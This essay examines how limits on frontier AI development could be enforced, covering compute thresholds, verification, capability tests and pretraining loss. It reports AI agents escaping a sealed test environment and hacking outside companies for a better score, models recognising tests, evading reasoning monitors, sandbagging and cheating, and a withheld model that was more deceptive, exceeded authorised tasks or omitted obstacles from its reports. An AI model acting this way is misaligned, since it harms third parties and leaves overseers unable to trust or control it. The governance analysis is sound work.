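# Why Limits on AI Development Depend on Technical Means of Enforcement

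## What it takes to enforce a limit on AI development

A limit on AI development is a rule about whether, when or on what terms someone may build or release an AI system. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop, but the idea came back in the summer of 2026, this time with much of the pressure coming from inside the companies.

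On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one) had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They did not call for a pause now, but asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools so that a pause would be possible later. The statement drew 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan,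 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

They also list "technical" and "governance" tools side by side without explaining how one affects the other. The claim here is that governance tools depend on technical ones, because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing which models it covers, where the computing power is, what its owners are using it for and whether someone is cheating. The claim applies even to a pause or a licence, which most people would class as governance because a legislature passes the rule and an agency enforces it.

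### Training, inference and compute

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training means setting or changing those numbers. Inference means running the finished model, as happens each time a customer types a question.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Engineers track its progress with a score called loss, which falls as the predictions improve. In reinforcement learning, the model then practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

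Compute is the computing work that training and inference require. Engineers measure it in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and also use "compute" to mean the chips that do the work. Compute attracts regulators because it depends on physical chips that someone has to buy, house and power. But the same chips can do both training and inference. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart because a model in training produces many trial answers, and producing answers is inference. An observer outside a busy data centre can tell that its chips are running, but little about what they are computing.

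Verification means checking another party's claim about what it has done without relying on its word. The party making the claim is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. An honest prover needs verification as much as a suspicious verifier does, because a company that has stopped training gains little from its restraint if its rivals cannot tell that it has stopped.

### Four kinds of limit

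A pause on training stops the work that makes models more capable. OpenAI paused its own model training in July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a breach had forced it to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody outside had to confirm that pause because the company was acting on its own, but a pause that binds competitors would need outside confirmation.

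Under a licensing system, by contrast, no one may build a model until a regulator agrees. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have worked in roughly this way for decades. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing advanced general-purpose models should have to register with an independent oversight body. It would grant licences on condition that the companies tested their models before release, managed risks and reported incidents. The proposal did not become law.

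A condition on deployment restricts how a model is released, but not how it is built. Senate negotiators were drafting one in September 2026, according to Reuters reporting recounted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests. A rule of this kind also leaves a gap, because a company can use a model internally, including for the research that produces the next model, without ever releasing it.

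Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI of a given capability is developed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a version in which, as Kaplan summarises it, each company would adopt "common limits", defined by loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross the next one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Unlike a pause, pacing allows training to continue, a distinction Amodei (2026) makes explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable while asking for legislation that would include speed limits.

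Enforcing these limits requires quite different amounts of knowledge. To enforce a total pause, an inspector has to know whether training is going on. To enforce pacing, the inspector needs a measure of how capable a model is, a way to apply it to models the company has not released, and some assurance that the company has disclosed all of them.

### The enforcement chain

Enforcing any limit a government sets on AI development involves the same five tasks. Someone has to define what triggers the rule, monitor the activity, check what companies claim, search for what they did not declare, and respond to breaches.

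The trigger is the measured quantity that decides whether the rule applies. Legislators have often used training compute, with a threshold in operations. Pachocki's proposal uses loss, which engineers measure on the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning. Two models with identical loss can differ a great deal after reinforcement learning, so a company that complied with a loss limit could still use it to make its models more capable.

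Frontier research happens inside companies, so outsiders can currently see little of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures for public use: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. The third is a compute allocation disclosure, a company's report of how it divides its compute among uses such as research and serving customers. Such a report would be useful for enforcing nearly any limit on training, but it is the company's own account.

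Someone outside the company has to check a developer's claims about its own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic gave it unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which helps those who trust METR but is less useful to a competitor or a foreign government. Even with its access, METR could not settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence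 had several plausible interpretations.

Amodei wants to make this kind of access permanent. He proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as an employee, who would verify a company's safety commitments and report incidents. He cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. Anthropic has committed to the arrangement, and White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman has said OpenAI will do the same.

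An evaluator inside a company can see how it uses its declared compute, the computing power it has reported. Finding undeclared compute, which a party has hidden or left out of its reports, takes a separate search. Nuclear powers had the same problem with missiles and test explosions, and relied partly on satellites and seismometers to detect them.

Inspections of declared data centres and searches for secret ones have to improve together, because a cheat can choose which kind of site to use. Suppose inspectors would catch a forbidden training run nine times in ten at a declared data centre and one time in ten at a secret one. A cheat who can afford a secret data centre will use it, and will face a one-in-ten chance of being caught however good inspections of declared sites become. Secret sites may be a remote worry for a domestic rule covering a few large American firms, but they are nearly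 the whole problem for a limit between rival states.

The last job is responding when a company breaks the limit, and a voluntary pact offers little help with that. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed in September 2026 to a pact that includes independent audits. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation but faces no legal penalty. The Senate draft has more force because the government could stop a release. If a company can challenge that decision in court, officials will need evidence that holds up before a judge, and that evidence has to come from the earlier jobs of measuring and checking.

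### Three versions of the claim

Making measurement and engineering central to enforcing limits on AI runs against a long-standing suspicion of technological fixes, which are engineered solutions offered in place of changes in behaviour, law or institutions. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), a paper about attempts to make machine-learning systems fair, describes a related mistake called the "solutionism trap", in which designers fail to see that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. A pause or a licence seems to avoid this trap, because society can hold off on building a dangerous system without first having to engineer a safer one.

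If enforcing a pause on AI development depends on technical means, supporters of a pause are also committing to an engineering project, which researchers already pursue under the name of technical AI governance. The more enforcement depends on technical means, the more this matters. Technical means here are instruments, measurements and engineered systems that produce evidence or physically restrict what a chip can do. Testimony, contracts, subpoenas and whistleblowers are ordinary means of investigation.

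The any-limit version of the claim is that no limit on AI development can hold without technical means. One good counterexample would refute it, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) come close to offering one in *How to pace the US frontier*. They wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a week after the July statement. They argue that the US government could make American companies pace frontier development today with essentially no further preparation. Their simplest option is a temporary pause that requires companies to use all their compute for inference serving outside customers. They think this rule is simple enough that a variety of methods would work to enforce it.

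This does not quite contradict the July signatories, who were writing about the whole frontier and an international effort, while Lifland and colleagues have American companies under American law in mind. Enforcement with "no further preparation" can also still involve technical evidence. An auditor checking whether a cluster of chips was serving customers would probably look at usage logs and network traffic, even if nobody invented them for that purpose. Still, it is hard to believe that a firm with thousands of employees could run a large secret training programme for long when any one of them could report it. The claim that any limit depends on technical means of enforcement therefore looks weak for companies in an open society, but stronger for a state that controls what its citizens may disclose.

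On the fine-limit version of the argument, ordinary investigation can enforce a blunt rule, and technical means become necessary only as the rule gets more precise. The other options that Lifland and colleagues describe mostly fit this pattern. One would require companies to devote at least, for example, 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research. It would need auditors deep inside the companies and a government able to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages. Another would cap the risk a company may run, for instance at less than 1% existential risk per month. Auditors would have to work out which interactions involved AI systems automating AI research, and assessors would have to put a number on the danger, which Lifland and colleagues concede is subjective.

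Some precise limits may need less technology than they first appear to, if they are drafted cleverly. Auditors would struggle to tell research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, so Lifland and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on the distinction. A company would have to publish the code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, which would remove much of the reason to cheat. The disclosure rule replaces a measurement that nobody knows how to make. Where precise limits do need technology, having it still matters, because a blunt rule stops harmless work along with the dangerous kind, and a government that can enforce only blunt rules may prefer to have none.

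The cost version is the most modest. It holds that limits can work without new technical means, but that such means make them cheaper, less intrusive and easier to agree on. Lifland and colleagues make a similar point when they add that preparation could make pacing more effective and less costly. The METR redactions are a small example of how this might work. Anthropic withheld evidence that it feared would help its rivals, and a method for confirming METR's conclusions without exposing that evidence would remove the objection. Companies and governments that would slow down if they could be sure others would too might then sign agreements they now refuse.

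Some refusals have causes other than a lack of verification. After Amodei published his proposal in September, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, accused American organisations of fearmongering and said that China had no plans to slow its AI development, according to White. Better verification could change that answer if it came from doubt that American companies would keep their word, but no technical instrument will change it if China simply means to catch up.

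## Using training compute to decide which models a rule covers

Legislators have mostly decided which models a rule covers by setting a threshold for the number of operations used in training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traces this choice to a period when the most dependable way to get a better model was to pretrain a bigger one on more text. Researchers had found scaling laws that let them forecast roughly how well a model would perform from the compute and data they planned to use, so a regulator could identify a worrying model before it was trained.

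Training compute is also a plain number, so a company can compare its plans with the law without a dispute over what "advanced" means. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard AI chip in 2025, if the chips sustain 40% of their peak speed. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million before salaries or failed experiments. Few organisations can afford that, so a rule set at that level does not affect universities or most startups.

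### The current thresholds

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of what it can do. Caputo nevertheless expects the number to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is officials' only firm cutoff. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and one of its explanatory recitals lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) among the activities that count.

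California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Department of Technology, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

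The American figure is older than either law. President Biden used it in an executive order in October 2023, along with a separate threshold for data centres that could perform 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but state laws still use the 10^26 threshold.

### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate pretraining compute with a short formula:

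operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter for each token. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish used the same approximation in a 2020 paper on scaling laws, before they co-founded Anthropic.

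For a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10^13), about twice what Caputo reports for leading models at the start of 2025, the formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations. This is nine times the European threshold and just under the American one. Training on about 11% more text would carry the model over the American threshold, so a developer could avoid SB 53 by stopping a little early.

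The calculation is harder for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The formula needs the number of parameters active for each token, which companies seldom publish. A LessWrong exchange under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) illustrates how far off an outsider's estimate can be. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of frontier models, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain its Claude Opus 4 series. After the company released new information in December 2026, he revised his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each. That gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations, which moves his estimate from above the legal threshold to below it. He also assumed that only one in eight parameters is active at a time, so using the total number of parameters in the formula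 would give nearly 6 × 10^26 for the same model.

Even an operation is an imprecise unit. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" whether the arithmetic is high-precision or low-precision, though chips do low-precision arithmetic much faster. Nesov says Nvidia's Rubin chips calculate 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with a common 16-bit format. Two companies could therefore use the same chips for the same number of weeks and report totals several times apart.

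Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count, because the model uses compute to write trial answers as well as to learn from them. Writing an answer takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10^25 model trains it on 3 trillion tokens of its own answers. The learning adds 9 × 10^24 operations, which brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, still under the threshold. Writing the answers adds another 3 × 10^24, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The natural reading of California's definition includes both, but the definition leaves open whether to count the compute used for answers the developer discarded, or for other AI models that graded the answers. Someone has to settle these questions before a company can know whether the law applies to it.

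### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, through better data, model designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined scores from many standard tests into a single scale and estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a developer can match the 9 × 10^25 model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations a year later and with 2.5 × 10^24 after two years, which is below even the European threshold. On the same assumptions about chips as before, a 100-day training run would need about 26,000 H100s at first, 4,300 after one year and 720 after two.

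A legislature could lower the threshold to keep up, but it would have to do so often. If progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of it.

The sixfold rate may be too fast for small developers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year, and the example model would still need about 2.5 × 10^25 operations after two years. But Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations to train any model, one ten-millionth of the American line, and they didn't test reinforcement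 learning or the methods that companies keep secret.

The size of the run may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. This helps regulators, because a method that saves a large company most of its compute may do much less for someone with a few hundred chips. I would treat the sixfold figure as the fast end of the range for anyone far from the frontier.

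A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models would cross California's threshold as chips improved and investment grew, bringing in developers the legislature had not meant to regulate. A threshold can cover too many models and still miss capable ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. A compute threshold is more likely to cover a model like Grok 4 than an equally capable one trained more efficiently.

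### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many took considerably fewer, and backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. On his account, the size of one training run has become a poor guide to capability. A company's total compute still matters a great deal, and he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

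OpenAI had already moved partly in this direction in 2025. Transformer reports that, by the research group Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 reached 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of chips at the time, and improving a finished base model through reinforcement learning was a way to make progress with less compute.

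McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in the July breakout. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI afterwards asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed.

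Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a draft federal bill it circulated in October uses that number. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that 10^25 was about 100 times below the compute of leading frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that this comparison does not hold for most Claude models, which used less than ten times the threshold and possibly less than the threshold itself. His concern about small companies is stronger. On the cost assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million,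 which a well-funded startup can afford. McCandlish responds that the lower threshold would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

The disclosure matters more for international agreements. The commenter backslashN called it "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring compute, and singled out a proposal known as Plan A. The plan assumes that countries could safely publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than the plan assumes, an unmonitored cluster becomes dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan allowed for and that a pause could not last as long.

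Nesov was less alarmed. He pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may well have used more. He guesses that Fable 5.0, from the company's top public line, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods discovered since would cut this to about 10^26. A covert project would still need tens of thousands of H100s for several months to match it. This is a reasonable defence of monitoring in 2026 but a weaker one for 2028, since another year of sixfold efficiency gains would cut the requirement to about 5,000 chips. Plan A might make the requirement fall faster. Finding better methods takes many experiments, which Kaplan says use much of the compute, and a cheat could read the results without running the experiments.

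Training compute for frontier models may also rise back above the threshold. Anthropic has put off its next big pretraining run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. A threshold at 10^26 would easily cover that model, but not models that matched it a year or two later using less compute than the threshold.

### Distillation and longer reasoning

Some methods of producing a capable model add little to a count of training operations. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Suppose the small model has 50 billion active parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Its training takes 3 × 10^24 operations, well below every threshold discussed here, even if the large model took a hundred times as many. California's definition adds up the compute a developer uses on one model and its later modifications,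 and a newly trained imitator is arguably neither the same model nor a modification of it. The European recital goes further because it counts synthetic data generation, which would include the compute used to produce the large model's outputs but not the compute used to train the large model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

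The other route is to use more compute when the model answers. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it replies, and it tends to do better on hard problems when it can work for longer. The developer can also have it make many attempts and keep the best. Neither method changes the weights, so neither counts as training. Caputo argues that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to stretch "quite far" to cover this source of capability. The gain varies. OpenAI's o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, scored 149 on Epoch AI's index against 147 for o3, a difference within the margin of error.

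Cost limits this gap for products with millions of users, because longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. It limits internal use much less, because a company can afford to run a model for days on one important research problem.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They say the threshold is meant only to pick out the few dozen models worth examining from many thousands, and other tests can then decide what happens to those models. Article 51 has this structure, since the Commission can add models based on their capabilities and must keep the criteria up to date. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the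 developer can verify the answer.

Compute does well on the first two of these criteria, and no measure of capability can match it on the first, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. It does worse on outside verification. AI companies treat their training totals as trade secrets, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's had a competitive downside. For now, a rule based on compute relies largely on each company's own calculations. That may be good enough within one country, where an investigator can subpoena the training logs and the engineers who kept them. A foreign government has access to neither and would have to estimate the number of operations from chips and electricity use.

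How precise a compute threshold needs to be depends on what crossing it triggers. If developers above the threshold must publish a safety plan and report incidents, a mistake does little harm, so a legislature can set the threshold low and accept that it will cover some models unnecessarily. Precision matters more when the rule requires a licence or bans training, because a threshold set too low stops harmless projects and one set too high misses the models the rule was written for.

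Updating the threshold is slow because California's department can only recommend a change, which the legislature must then pass. If that takes a year, the capability the old threshold stood for will have become up to six times cheaper. Some proposals avoid this problem by covering companies based on their total research spending instead of the size of any one model. California may also come to rely less on the threshold. In November 2026 the Governor's office, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommended baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testers would then need a way to measure a model's capabilities at each stage.

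## Measuring what a model can do

Companies that test for dangerous abilities mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that would call for stronger safeguards or for holding the model back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading AI companies founded, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

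Once a company has named the ability, it needs an indirect way to test for it, because nobody can run a real attack. In one design, novices work through a simulation of an attack's main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much more often the assisted group succeeds. The testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They then compare the result with the threshold, and the company decides what to do.

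Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the kind of test report companies publish when they release a model, treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

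Even the comparison between two groups of novices is hard to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But a trial of this size can miss a large effect. Suppose one novice in ten succeeds without a model and one in five succeeds with it, and researchers split 153 people evenly. The expected gap is 10 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is about 5.7 points. Researchers usually call a gap significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, so this trial would miss a doubling of the success rate more often than not. Trials like this are also slow. The results came out in February 2026, when companies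 were already selling newer models.

### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

How well a model does on a test depends partly on the tester. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* measures elicitation by how much performance improves when researchers optimise the model's prompts, tools and scaffold (the software that lets it act over many steps). A tester who skips this work gets a lower score from the same model. This error always makes the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

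Outside testers are especially exposed to this problem. A 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that the UK's AI Safety Institute had received only shallow access to that model, whereas Google DeepMind had let its outside testers turn down or switch off safety filters. With the filters on, a tester may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous skill or the filters are hiding it. The model's users may eventually find out, because they have far more time and can use techniques invented after the test.

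The same difficulty affects comparisons between companies. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, with 179.4 for its own Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI models in their public one, so some of the three-point gap may come from the different configurations.

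Better elicitation does not help when the test is too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Once every strong model is near that limit, the scores still separate weak models from strong ones but don't show how much stronger one leading model is than another.

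Saturation is a particular problem for capability thresholds because a company that wants to release a model needs evidence of what the model cannot do. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have safety frameworks that justify releases partly by placing an upper bound on risk. A company has such a bound if its model fails a hard test, but if the model passes, the company knows only that its ability is at or above the level of the test. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved yet, which would at least leave room for higher scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

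### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than outside it. This matters most for alignment tests, which examine whether a model deceives people or exceeds its permissions, because good behaviour in the test is useful evidence only if it carries over to ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), records more signs than before that the model knew it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

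A model's awareness of being tested can make its results hard to interpret. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour on four models that had gone through the later stages of training together. According to 机器之心, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where lower scores are better. The models with larger and stronger pretraining did better, which Kaplan considers preliminary evidence that strong pretraining helps a model learn good behaviour. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it notices an audit would get the same score.

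The equivalent worry for capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately fails a dangerous task it could do. METR looked for this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions designed to show whether the measurements could be misleading.

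That method depends on the model writing down reasoning that reflects what it is doing, and models now do this less reliably. OpenAI has found that as pretraining improves, models can complete more tasks without written reasoning. It has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. A clean result from the 2025 method would therefore be weaker evidence today.

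### Jumps between test dates

A test measures one model on one day, and a company usually has a better model soon afterwards. Anthropic's internal models scored 175.8 on its capability index in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. None of them was on sale by early December. Suppose a rule had set a limit of 180 and required a test every three months, in August and November. The August model would have passed, and the company could have used the September model, which was over the limit, for two months before the November test found a model more than six points over.

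Testing every model when its training ends would close most of this gap if the rule covered models the company never released. A company could also set the threshold below the level that worries it, to leave a margin for progress between tests. The size of the margin would then depend on a forecast of how fast models will improve, and Mowshowitz's doubt about step changes applies to that forecast too.

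Despite these weaknesses, tests sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the following month. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the company said the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two of them it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

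OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a highly competitive market, which is good evidence that internal tests can constrain a company. But OpenAI also chose the tests, ran them, set the standard and decided what failing meant. If it had set a lower standard, outsiders would have had little way of knowing.

### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

In late November 2026 the companies began to argue publicly about a measure the whole industry might use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using pretraining loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Companies usually keep these numbers secret because competitors can tell from them how good a company's pretraining is.

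Loss measures how poorly a model predicts real text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next word. If that probability was 0.5, the loss for the word is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If it was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The tester does the same for every token in a long text the model has not seen in training and averages the losses.

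Perplexity is the same information on a different scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4o has a loss (or "log-perplexity") of 0.904, which is a perplexity of about 2.5. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, or a perplexity of about 2.1.

Pachocki thinks prediction underlies most of what these models can do. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a program that predicts a text well has to store only the places where it guessed wrong. He thinks training a better compressor produces the intelligence, and most other techniques make use of it. Loss, which measures prediction error, is a single number that does not saturate as quickly as an exam, and it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Engineers can also watch it fall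 during pretraining and stop before it reaches a limit, whereas a company that relies on an exam for finished models learns that it has crossed the line only once the model exists.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for common limits. Developers could cross a limit after reaching certain milestones, one of which is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of almost exactly 2, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects auditing methods to weaken and models to become more aware of evaluations.

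Two days later METR published an analysis of the chart, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham. It fits two straight lines to the models' losses, which OpenAI had measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, about two and a half months later. At the old rate, it would take almost a year and a half.

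The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research in one model around March 2026 and scaled up quickly from there. If so, part of the speed-up is a one-off catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. METR also found that the capability index did not speed up as much. These doubts affect forecasts of when a company will reach a limit, but they matter less to the limit itself, which applies whenever the loss reaches it.

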